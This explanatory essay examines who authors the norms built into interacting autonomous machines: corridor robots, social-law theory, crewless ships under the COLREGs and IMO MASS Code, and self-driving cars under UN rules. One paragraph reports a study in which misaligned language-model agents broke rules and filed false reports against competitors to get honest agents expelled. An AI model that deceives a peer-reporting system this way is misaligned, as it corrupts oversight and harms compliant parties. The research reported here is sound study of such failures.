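# Who writes the norms built into autonomous agents that interact: ships, cars, trading algorithms and software agents

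## What is a built-in norm, and why does it matter who writes it?

A built-in norm is a rule of conduct that designers put into the software of an autonomous machine, or into the system through which the machine acts. Crewless ships, self-driving cars, trading algorithms and software agents all have such rules because they interact with others of their kind, and there must be a way to determine who yields, what distance is safe and which orders a market accepts. Lawmakers, standards bodies, companies and programmers each write part of these rules.

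Two delivery robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, and it is too narrow for them to pass each other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses this layout as a test case. Each robot must decide beforehand whether to go in at all, and once inside it must be ready to back out. If both robots run the same program, being identical contributes to the problem. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of how robots handle doorways, hallways and crossings, that identical robots with identical information face several equally good solutions and have no basis for choosing one. Without a tie-breaking rule, they can block each other or dodge back and forth.

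Engineers decide which robot goes first in very different ways. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (Moraes, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) simulates two wheeled robots with arms in a space four metres square. It compares a fixed rule, under which Robot 1 always goes first, with a rule that considers which robot is carrying a load. At a crossing the two rules did equally well, and every trial ended in about 21 seconds. In a narrow aisle the fixed rule ran out of time in all 100 trials, while the load-sensitive rule succeeded in all 100. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives priority to a stalled robot within 6 cm of its target, and otherwise uses a weighted lottery intended to be fair. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026)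 sets no order. Six small robots crossed paths without communicating, in two runs. Each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 cm between the runs, yet the same robot passed first in one and last in the other.

Which robot waits can therefore depend on a number in its name, the load it carries, a lottery, or a couple of centimetres' difference in position. Somebody chose each of these methods, and a designer who sets no order is also making a choice, because that leaves the order to chance.

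### Agents and norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system that perceives its surroundings, reacts to changes, pursues goals and interacts with others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a broader definition, which includes a program that merely controls a heating system. It adds that no existing software agent sets its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. This matters here because it means that someone wanted every agent in this field to get something done.

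A norm says what an agent must, may or must not do towards others. Logicians write O(p) for "p is obligatory", P(p) for "p is permitted" and F(p) for "p is forbidden". Each can be defined in terms of the others, so F(p) means the same as O(not p), and P(p) the same as not O(not p). Alcaraz also describes constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For Moraes and colleagues, a robot counts as inside the shared zone when its position falls within a certain rectangle, and a conflict exists when the predicted distance between the robots drops below a set minimum. These definitions help determine what the robots must do, so whoever draws the rectangle writes part of the rule on yielding.

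Some researchers use the word "norm" more narrowly. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a regularity as a norm only if members of the group sustain it by rewarding and punishing one another, and only if a similar group could have settled on something else. A rule that a programmer copies into every robot fails the first condition, since no robot follows it because of how the others react. The logicians' wider sense suits built-in norms better, but the second condition is still relevant, because whoever writes a norm has something to decide only if the norm could have been different.

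### Preventing a violation or punishing it

An exchange can program its computers to reject any order above a certain size before it reaches the market, so no trader can break the limit. A driver can break a speed limit but may have to pay a fine. Computer scientists call the first method regimentation and the second enforcement or sanctioning. According to *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), regimentation makes violations impossible but reduces the agents' autonomy, while sanctions only discourage violations.

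Prevention is often the safer choice, but *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, describes two drawbacks. Someone must be able to build the barrier, and the barrier makes no exception for a driver who has to speed in an emergency. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that preventing every forbidden action is often difficult or impossible.

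Building a norm into a machine also shifts power from courts to programmers. In the working definition in Hildebrandt's *Legal Norm*, a legal norm attaches a legal effect to certain conditions, which distinguishes it from a physical regularity such as apples falling downward. A machine's rejection of an order is more like the falling apple. If someone breaks a speed limit, a court can later decide that the breach was justified, but when a machine refuses to act, its programmer has in effect already decided the case, perhaps without having thought of it.

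A norm's reach also depends on where it is built in. An exchange's filter binds everyone who trades there, but a keep-right rule in one company's robots binds only those robots, so a rival's robot may still keep left.

### Rules with winners and losers

Suppose the corridor is wide enough for two robots to pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Each robot gets 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other. In each cell, robot A's payoff comes first.

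| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination problem, because both agreements serve both robots equally and neither robot gains by departing from an agreement once it is in place. Someone has to write the agreement, but who writes it makes little difference to either robot.

In a narrower corridor, one robot must wait. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1. If both robots go or both wait, neither gets through.

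| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are again two workable agreements, and under either one, neither robot gains by being the only one to break it. But A's owner prefers the top right cell, and B's owner prefers the bottom left.

Suppose there is no rule and each robot chooses at random. The only balance point is for each to go with probability 2/3, because going then earns an average of 2 × 1/3 and yielding earns 1 × 2/3, which are equal. The robots fail to get through in five meetings out of nine, and each averages 2/3. Under a rule that always sends the other robot first, the robot that yields gets 1. Even the loser under a lopsided rule therefore does better than it would with no rule, and has reason to follow the rule. This gives power to whoever writes the rule, who can hand A the larger share by writing "A first" and still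 expect B to comply.

If one warehouse owns both robots, the total is 3 either way and how it is split hardly matters. If competitors own them, B's owner bears a delay at every meeting so that A can go faster. A fair lottery would give each side 1.5 on average, and letting loaded robots through first would favour whichever firm carries more. Writing the norm is then political, because whoever writes it divides gains between parties who want different divisions, and whether they have any right to do so is a question of legitimacy. Engineering tests can easily miss how the gains are divided. Moraes and colleagues report success rates, completion times, distances, safety stops and conflicts, but none of these measures shows which robot waited.

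Human conventions show that such shares can be both arbitrary and firmly held. Anagnou and Salge recount the economist Peyton Young's example of sharecropping, in which a landowner and a labourer split the harvest. In survey data from more than 300 villages in India, nearly everyone in a village split the crop in the same proportion, but another village with much the same soil, rainfall and size of holdings might split it quite differently. The environment helps explain why people share the crop at all, but it does not set the percentages.

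### Social laws

The classic theory of built-in norms began with a Stanford project that planned to put about 100 robots in one building, each programmed by a different member of the department. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes two extreme ways to run such a building. One programmer could control everything, which was unrealistic, or the robots could negotiate whenever they met, which might leave them negotiating at every step. The paper proposes a middle course, a "social law" that rules out some actions in advance, so that each programmer can plan freely within it and count on the others to follow it. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

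They worked this out on a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Under their simplest law, all robots follow one fixed circuit that snakes through the whole grid. Robots never collide, even if they are blind, but a trip to a nearby point can take on the order of *n*² steps. Their better law requires that robots can see their immediate neighbours and that the grid is large relative to the number of robots. Robots follow one-way lanes and pass through junctions in order of arrival. A trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps then takes about *t* + 2*n*. On a 100 by 100 grid, a 100-step trip takes roughly 300 steps, compared with as many as 10,000 under the simplest law.

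If two robots reach a junction at the same moment, the one travelling along a column goes first. The paper gives no reason for preferring columns, and none is needed because the robots are interchangeable. If one firm's robots had worked the columns and another's the rows, the same rule would have settled a commercial dispute in favour of the first firm.

Shoham and Tennenholtz then generalized the problem, using the term "focal states" for certain situations an agent may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The law must prohibit enough to keep other agents from disrupting the plan, while still leaving the agent a lawful plan. They proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. Checking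 a proposed law is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The proof converts a standard logic puzzle, in which a set of true-or-false choices must satisfy a list of conditions, into the problem of finding a law. Each condition becomes a step from one state to the next, and each possible choice becomes an action that moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the opposite action. A law that lets the agent complete every step therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, so a fast general method for finding laws would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

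The result is less discouraging because a designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start. The problem also becomes tractable under some restrictions. One set requires that few transitions can alter any given state, that the number of focal states stays below a fixed limit, and that the plans are short and pass through a predictable sequence of states. Another requires that an agent's state splits into a modest number of separate parts, such as position and arm posture, and that only a few laws apply to each part.

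The assumptions matter more to the question of authorship than the complexity does. The theory has many programmers but only one lawmaker, who wants every agent to reach its goals. All agents have the same abilities, live under the same law and obey it. Obedience is listed among the harder assumptions to relax. A law counts as useful or not regardless of how long anyone waits, so "A yields" and "B yields" both pass. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing the useful law that constrains agents least. This is a sensible guard against needlessly restrictive laws, but it can't decide between the two rules in the narrow corridor, because they constrain agents equally.

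*On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) considers agents that each have their own designer, and for which some laws may be irrational to follow. A stable law must guarantee each agent some minimum payoff, and neither agent may be able to guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the other keeps it. In the yielding table, both orders of passage qualify if the minimum is 1, and neither does if it is 2. A lawmaker can therefore use stability to identify the rules that rivals will keep, but not to choose among them.

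### Four layers of authorship

Outside the theory there is seldom a single lawmaker. A norm usually passes through several hands before a machine acts on it, and authors at each layer fill in what the layer above left open. At sea, for instance, the top layer includes the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions, which their drafters wrote for human crews. For two robots in a corridor the layers might look like this:

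| Layer | Usual authors | What they might write |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or statute | States, parliaments | Operators must keep their machines from causing injury |
| Technical standard or guidance | Standards bodies, regulators, industry committees | Robots in shared aisles keep a minimum distance |
| Company specification | Manufacturer or operator | A loaded robot goes before an empty one |
| Code and parameters | Programmers, engineers | The distance in centimetres, how far ahead to predict, what happens in a tie |

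The bottom layer can look like housekeeping. Moraes and colleagues sum up the logic of their load-sensitive rule in a priority score for each robot:

P = αL + βQ − γD − δC

L is 1 if the robot is loaded and 0 if not, Q is the urgency of its task, D is its distance from the shared zone, and C is the cost of a predicted conflict. The Greek letters are weights. In the original program, load and conflict worked as fixed rules, and the formula is shorthand for them. But in a system that did compute the score, an engineer who raised β far enough would let urgent empty robots pass loaded ones. The company's specification would then no longer describe what happens in the aisle, and no legislature would notice the change. Rules from different layers can also contradict each other, and then a priority order, which someone also has to write, determines which rule gives way first.

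### Norms from instructions and from other agents

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe norms in older multi-agent systems as formulas that software could check, such as an obligation on agent A to pay a fee if it enters a park. Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly get their norms from training and from plain-language instructions, such as an instruction to respect privacy. The instruction has an author, but Bădică and colleagues think it is practically impossible to know how the model interprets "privacy".

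Agents can easily break such norms. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents written rules adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising policies and a UN code on fisheries, and let them report one another's violations. Any report removed the accused agent. Half the agents were models the researchers had trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. These agents broke the rules more often. In two of the three simulated settings, they also filed false reports against competitors, so the system expelled well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the others.

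Agents can also arrive at a norm that nobody wrote. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The whole population settled on one name, which varied between runs. The experimenters had, however, written the payoffs that rewarded matching. A follow-up, which used simulated agents for the larger populations, found that above a certain population size the agents settled on the same word every time, because interaction had amplified preferences that the models acquired in training.

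## Who writes the collision rules for ships without crews?

Ships without crews have to follow the COLREGs, the collision rules that governments wrote for ships with crews. In May 2026 the member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which keeps the COLREGs unchanged. The COLREGs leave many key terms undefined, so what a crewless ship does when it meets another vessel depends a good deal on the firm that writes its navigation software, the private society that inspects it, and the country whose flag it flies (the flag state).

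### What the COLREGs require

The main rules on who yields apply to vessels in sight of one another and cover three kinds of encounter. If two power-driven ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass left side to left side. If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. It must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid passing ahead of the other ship, which is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. A ship overtaking another, meaning that it approaches from within a 135-degree arc centred on the other's stern, must keep clear.

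The head-on rule works like an agreement between two robots to keep right, and neither ship loses by it. When two ships cross, one has to lose time, as in the narrow corridor, and the treaty determines which one by their positions. A ship that gives way in one crossing may keep its course and speed in the next, so no owner always benefits. Another rule ranks vessels by type, so a power-driven ship gives way, for example, to a sailing vessel or one engaged in fishing. Autonomous ships could in principle have received their own rank.

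The stand-on vessel must at first hold its course. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action, and it must manoeuvre once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. The give-way vessel must act early and make a substantial change. The treaty does not define any of these terms by a distance or a number of minutes.

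Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and whatever other means suit the conditions. Under Rule 2, mariners who obey the other rules are still not excused if they neglect a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", even one that no rule lists. Rule 2 also requires them to allow for special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. On a crewless ship, the programmer has to decide beforehand when to allow such a departure.

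*Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) traces the first recorded sailing rule to a signal book that Admiral Lord Howe compiled in 1776. In the next century Trinity House, a corporation of mariners in London, suggested rules that took account of steamships. Governments later took over, and by 1864 Britain and France had a standard set, which more than 30 countries adopted. The present COLREGs date from 1972 and came into force in 1977.

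The collision rules were written for officers on watch, and students at maritime academies often learn them word for word. Even so, a European training project with roughly 1,500 participants concluded that the rules are not easy to understand or apply, so the vague wording that some engineers complain about is an old problem.

### A review that kept the treaty

Before writing new rules, the IMO checked whether its existing treaties could cover autonomous ships. In the first step of this "regulatory scoping exercise", states looked for gaps in the treaties. The Marshall Islands reviewed the COLREGs with support from China, Japan, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and the United States, and 44 member states attended the September 2019 meeting that considered the results. The second step, which ended in May 2021, recommended remedies. The exercise sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, and Hannaford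 and colleagues report its recommendations for the COLREGs at each degree.

| Degree | Kind of ship | Remedy for the COLREGs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew aboard, with automated processes and decision support | Equivalents or new interpretations |
| 2 | Remote control, with crew aboard who can take over | Interpretation, amendment or both |
| 3 | Remote control, nobody aboard | Interpretation, amendment or both |
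| 4 | The ship makes its own decisions | Amendment |

The exercise recommended that the COLREGs keep as much of their current content as possible, even for the fourth degree. It still rated them a high-priority instrument. The issues it listed for attention were who counts as the master or the crew, what watchkeeping means, and how lights, shapes and sound signals should work. From the second degree upwards, the list also included the remote operator's responsibility.

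The milder remedy may not be legally available. MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) says that the treaty allows only narrow exemptions, for vessels of special construction or purpose that cannot comply with the rules on lights, shapes and sound-signalling equipment. It also says that the treaty contains no general power to accept an equivalent. If that reading is right, states would have to amend the treaty even for adaptations that participants in the exercise hoped to make by interpretation.

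In 2021, IMO concluded that a single goal-based instrument covering all four degrees of autonomy would be preferable for its treaties as a whole. This instrument became the MASS Code.

### A voluntary code and a slipping timetable

States and industry bodies wrote the Code together. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, China drafted the forms for the safety certificates, and the United Kingdom proposed an alternative to part of them. The United Kingdom also submitted changes to the preamble and definitions, and Russia submitted wording changes throughout the Code.

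Classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, also contributed to the MASS Code. Their association, IACS (2026), says it contributed terminology, definitions and technical input on several chapters. In February 2026 it joined Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom in proposing draft text in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026).

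Most delegations wanted to finish the Code, but the Cook Islands objected that the draft gave too little weight to the human element. It also asked how the IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers who might need it, particularly those from developing countries. The committee recorded the concern and adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument.

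The date for a binding version has moved several times. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan to adopt the voluntary text in the second half of 2024 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. By December 2024 the IMO had moved these dates to 2026 and 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) still reported that the Code could become mandatory as early as 2028.

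IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) sets out a timetable in which work on the mandatory text begins in 2028. The text is to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

Even 2032 may be too early. In May several delegations called the schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036, and the working group that finished the Code agreed that 2032 was ambitious. The plan also depends on an "experience-building phase", in which states collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary Code, but the group ran out of time to design that phase in May.

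That task passed to the committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of 5 December the phase has no framework or reporting template. The Norwegian classification society DNV notes in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that states may adopt the mandatory Code without completing the phase, so evidence from real voyages could come too late to shape the Code.

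### What the Code requires

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It applies function by function rather than sorting ships by the four degrees of autonomy. It can cover a ship with people aboard if software navigates the ship and the flag state finds the existing treaties impracticable or insufficient for navigation by software.

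The navigation chapter is goal-based, which means it sets a result and lets the builder show how the ship achieves it. A prescriptive rule might instead specify a piece of equipment or a distance. The chapter's goal is safe navigation. To meet it, a ship should comply with SOLAS and the COLREGs, and its navigation system should have a means of following the COLREGs to prevent collisions.

The Code then lists the expected performance. Changes of course or speed should be timely, within safe operating limits and based on an assessment of the risk. They should not create another situation that is intolerably dangerous to the ship, to others or to the marine environment. "Timely" gives an engineer little more guidance than "early" does in the COLREGs.

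The main addition is continuous situational awareness. The navigation system should at all times monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation", analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. Rule 5 already requires a constant lookout that allows a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision, but its drafters had a human watchkeeper in mind. The new duty makes perception and prediction part of a machine's specification. It does not list what information is necessary, because that depends on the conditions for which the flag state has approved the ship.

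The Code also keeps a human master responsible for every ship in every mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on board if other people are. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The master approves the voyage plan and must have the means to intervene. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

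The Code is based on the understanding that autonomous ships have no privilege over conventional ships, so a crewless freighter that meets a fishing boat gives way like any other freighter. Giving autonomous ships priority would require amending the COLREGs.

### Horns, radio calls and the human in charge

Ships signal their manoeuvres by whistle. One short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", and officers often confirm their intentions to each other by short-range radio. The Maritime Executive observes that the Code does not specifically require systems to evaluate audible signals or radio hails, and that most autonomous navigation systems cannot do so. It was describing a draft of the Code from February 2026, but the adopted text has no such requirement either.

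The Code adopts the COLREGs by reference, including the Rule 5 duty to keep a lookout by hearing, so a ship with no means of detecting sound would still be in breach. However, the Code has no test for whether a ship can detect sound. Remote operation is a partial answer, because the control station ashore should be able to monitor what the ship receives by radio and reply over the ship's radio, so a person can answer a hail. This works only while the link holds and someone is listening, and detecting a horn also requires microphones.

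In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, identifies an apparent contradiction in the draft Code. It defines "autonomous" as determining control actions without human intervention, yet it also requires human oversight and control. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over. Friedman doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code in practice. The adopted text kept both provisions.

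The definition and the oversight duty can be partly reconciled, because the definition concerns what a process does under specified conditions and the duty concerns who is responsible for it. Software may choose a turn by itself while a person watches and can cancel it. But an operator who must always be ready to take over has to follow the traffic closely, which reduces the saving in labour. The flag state, which approves the staffing of the remote centre, must decide how many ships one person may watch. The Code gives the example of a centre approved for one ship. If the centre takes on a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need review.

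Michael Kei, a vice president of the American classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that the industry's attention is also shifting from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. If most ships end up operating this way, people will still use their judgement to fill many of the gaps in the COLREGs, but they will do so from ashore, using whatever information the ships' sensors send them.

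### Should the COLREGs change?

The Code is voluntary and could not amend a treaty, so it postponed a years-old dispute over whether to change the collision rules. Some of the specialists reviewed by Hannaford and colleagues think autonomous ships should follow the existing rules, because the first of them will sail among ships with crews. Others want limited amendments, and a third view is that teaching the rules better would prevent more collisions than rewriting them. A 2020 report for Finland's transport ministry took a middle position, recommending that autonomous ships comply like any other vessel. But it also described clarification as useful and listed Rules 2, 5 and 6 (the last on safe speed) among the difficult ones.

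Hannaford and colleagues also surveyed licensed deck officers, who have to apply the rules at sea. The officers compared original COLREG provisions with proposed amendments and judged which would better preserve safety in waters shared with ships of the third or fourth degree of autonomy. They favoured small changes to some terms and definitions. They wanted to be able to tell autonomous ships from others, and they did not want numbers in the rules. Officers with more experience were slightly more open to change than those with less. The survey was exploratory, its sample was limited, and two or three experts had drafted the options, so the results are better evidence of which changes officers favour than of how strongly they favour them.

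The officers agree with MarineLink on identification. MarineLink proposes special lights, shapes and sound signals for autonomous ships, and a new marker in AIS, the transponder system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. Watchkeepers who know that nobody is aboard the other ship will not waste time waiting for someone to answer their horn.

A light that identifies autonomous ships has two problems. Some officers who expect the machine to be cautious might press ahead and leave it to avoid them, which would weaken the rule that autonomous ships have the same duties as other ships. An approaching officer also could not tell from the light whether anyone can hear, because under the MASS Code a ship may change its mode of operation during a voyage, or navigate by software with a full crew on the bridge. A signal for "no one on watch aboard" would be more useful, but it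 would have to change whenever the mode did.

Under the COLREGs, two vessels are "in sight" of each other only when one can be observed visually from the other. MarineLink reports that American courts have accepted only observation by the human eye, not by radar. The legal status of infrared and ordinary cameras is less clear, which matters a great deal in practice for ships that rely on machine lookout.

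Whether a camera counts as sight matters because the head-on, crossing and overtaking rules apply only between vessels in sight of each other. In fog, a separate rule applies: there is no stand-on vessel, and every ship has to proceed with caution. Under a strict reading, two ships with nobody aboard could never be in sight of each other, so the head-on, crossing and overtaking rules would never apply between them, even in clear weather. Nobody proposes applying the rules that way. States could solve this by agreeing that a suitable camera counts as sight, but they would then have to decide how good the camera must be and how much of the other ship it must show.

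People disagree most about whether the rules should include numbers. MarineLink argues that software needs quantities where the treaty has phrases such as "risk of collision" and "safe distance". It proposes an annex to the COLREGs for autonomous systems, with detection ranges, stand-off distances and decision points for avoiding manoeuvres. The officers are understandably reluctant, since a three-mile margin that is comfortable for two small coasters may be tight for two large ships at full speed, and impossible in a crowded strait.

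Because the treaty gives no numbers, the programmers of crewless ships have to choose them. Suppose two such ships approach each other at right angles on a collision course, each at 15 knots, so the gap between them closes at about 21 knots. The programmer of the give-way ship has decided that a turn at three nautical miles is early enough. The programmer of the stand-on ship has decided that a give-way ship that has not acted by four miles is failing in its duty. The stand-on ship therefore manoeuvres about 11 minutes before the predicted collision, nearly three minutes before the other ship would have turned. The give-way ship then has to deal with a vessel that its programmer expected to hold course, even though both programmers followed the treaty as they read it.

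An annex would remove that mismatch between machines, and it could scale the figures to a ship's length and speed, which would answer part of the officers' objection. Officers on crewed ships would keep their discretion and could look up when a machine is due to turn, but machines could not use the annex to predict when an officer will turn. The annex also would not settle how to apply Rule 2, because no table can list all the cases in which good seamanship requires a ship to depart from the table's figures.

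Shared numbers would spare each maker from defending its own, but a number fixed too soon could exclude a design that is safe in some other way. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping, focused on moving quickly in its paper for the May 2026 session. It asked for standardised data, a search for barriers to the technology's uptake, and strict timelines for the mandatory Code. Some delegations, by contrast, warned that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

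The argument for a limited annex seems stronger, because someone will choose the distances with or without one, and an annex would let every navigator read them.

### Who fills the gaps

Under the MASS Code, approval begins with the "submitter", the company that wants to put the ship into service. The submitter writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, and defines an operational envelope: where the ship may sail, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks people and software each perform. It then has the risks assessed. The submitter and the flag state agree on the criteria for judging whether the ship meets the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The flag state may also agree to waive chapters of the Code's goal-based part, depending on how the ship operates.

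Within that envelope, the navigation software supplier's engineers decide at what distance the give-way ship turns, how wide a berth it leaves, and how long the stand-on ship waits for it to give way before acting itself. They also choose how to turn the COLREGs into logic, and what the ship does when it meets several vessels at once. The Code requires software to be transparent, auditable and traceable to the firms responsible for it. It also requires developers to prevent "unintended bias", in a single sentence that does not explain what bias in a ship's software would be. None of these requirements specifies any of the distances.

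Classification societies have a role between the supplier and the state. A flag state can issue the safety certificate itself or leave this to an organisation it recognises, commonly a classification society. The societies have also supplied definitions for the Code, and its footnotes on computer systems and their security refer readers to requirements written by IACS, the societies' international association. Classification societies may therefore both help write the technical requirements and certify the ships.

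According to DNV, IMO auditors check classification societies' construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers against the IMO's goals. These audits do not cover collision-avoidance software.

The flag state makes the final decision and can ask for more documents, impose operating conditions or refuse approval. To use these powers well, it needs people who understand the software. According to the IMO report, delegations at the May 2026 session heard that many developing countries have limited technical expertise and regulatory preparedness for overseeing such ships. A flag state in that position would have to rely on a classification society, or on the company applying for approval, to judge whether a ship turns early enough.

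## Who decides how a self-driving car reads traffic law?

The company that builds a self-driving car decides how its software reads traffic law, and public authorities then judge whether that reading is acceptable. Lawmakers wrote traffic codes, like the COLREGs, for people, and much of the wording relies on a driver's judgement. A code may require drivers to keep a safe distance or merge with care without giving a figure for either. Every country has its own traffic code, and in the United States every state does, whereas ships have one set of collision rules worldwide.

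In June 2026 a UN forum voted on the first worldwide requirements for automated driving systems (ADSs), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. An ADS must follow local traffic rules and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker works out what such a driver would do and must show that its cars meet that standard.

### Who writes what

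National and state codes bind drivers. At the international level, two Geneva forums work under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In slides on UNECE's legal instruments, Guichard (2023) distinguishes the 1949 and 1968 road traffic conventions from the 1958 and 1998 vehicle agreements. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) oversees the conventions, which set common rules for how people drive. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes technical rules for vehicles under the two agreements.

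That division was clear as long as a person did the driving. An ADS falls under WP.29 because it is vehicle equipment, but also under WP.1 because it drives. The 1968 convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has treated this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with the technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation. The amendment leaves the details of how an ADS should drive to those regulations and laws.

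WP.1 has so far worked mainly through resolutions, which guide governments without binding them. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle-regulation documents, lists one from 2018 on deploying highly and fully automated vehicles. A later one, described in CLEPA's *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules*, covers what people may do in the car while the system drives. A group of experts has been drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic, and was scheduled to meet in December 2025, according to the United Nations timetable *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025). WP.29 went ahead with its vehicle rules while that instrument was still being drafted.

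### Two texts and one vote

WP.29 voted on two closely related texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 agreement, which uses type approval. An authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other member countries recognise the approval. The other text, a global technical regulation (GTR) that GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, comes under the 1998 agreement. Its members include the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks later.

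Despite the vote, Regulation No. 185 is still a draft under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, which puts its number in square brackets. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. Press reports were therefore premature about the Regulation. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) described the rules as adopted, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to enter into force in roughly a month.

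| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| How it reaches makers | Authorities approve vehicle types against it | Each country decides how much to write into its own law |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Established by the June vote |

Objections on that scale look unlikely, since the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom all supported the text. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the Regulation when it takes effect, is not bound by it.

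The June vote adopted the GTR, but by itself it changed nothing for American makers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, a favourable vote formally establishes a GTR. Member countries are then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why they have decided they cannot.

### What the texts require

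Under paragraph 4.1.2.6 of the January 2026 draft of the GTR, an ADS "shall comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's main association. The rest of the sentence limits this duty to the law of the area where the car operates, presumably including its exceptions. Paragraph 3.1 sets the general standard of a competent and careful human driver. The UN Regulation also requires compliance with traffic rules and applies the same standard, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*.

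Other requirements in the draft GTR are just as broad. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from another law firm, Sidley, the car's driving must not cause a collision, and the car must detect and respond to relevant objects and events and aim to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology.

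Both texts rely on the maker's own account of why the car is safe, rather than on pass marks. The maker has to run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. It tests the car in simulation, on a track and on the road. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and keeps monitoring the cars after sale. According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

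A numerical rule for giving way at a pedestrian crossing might require a car to stop from 30 miles an hour within a fixed distance of a dummy stepping off the kerb. In a safety case, the maker might instead claim that the car gives way as a careful driver would, explain how it predicts who is about to cross, and support the claim with simulations and road data. A safety case can cover crossings that no test track reproduces. But the maker also chooses what "about to cross" means, and the authority starts from that definition.

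### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The "competent and careful driver" in the UN texts is not a real person, so someone has to define the concept. Under draft guidance summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this is the manufacturer's job. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better than the others.

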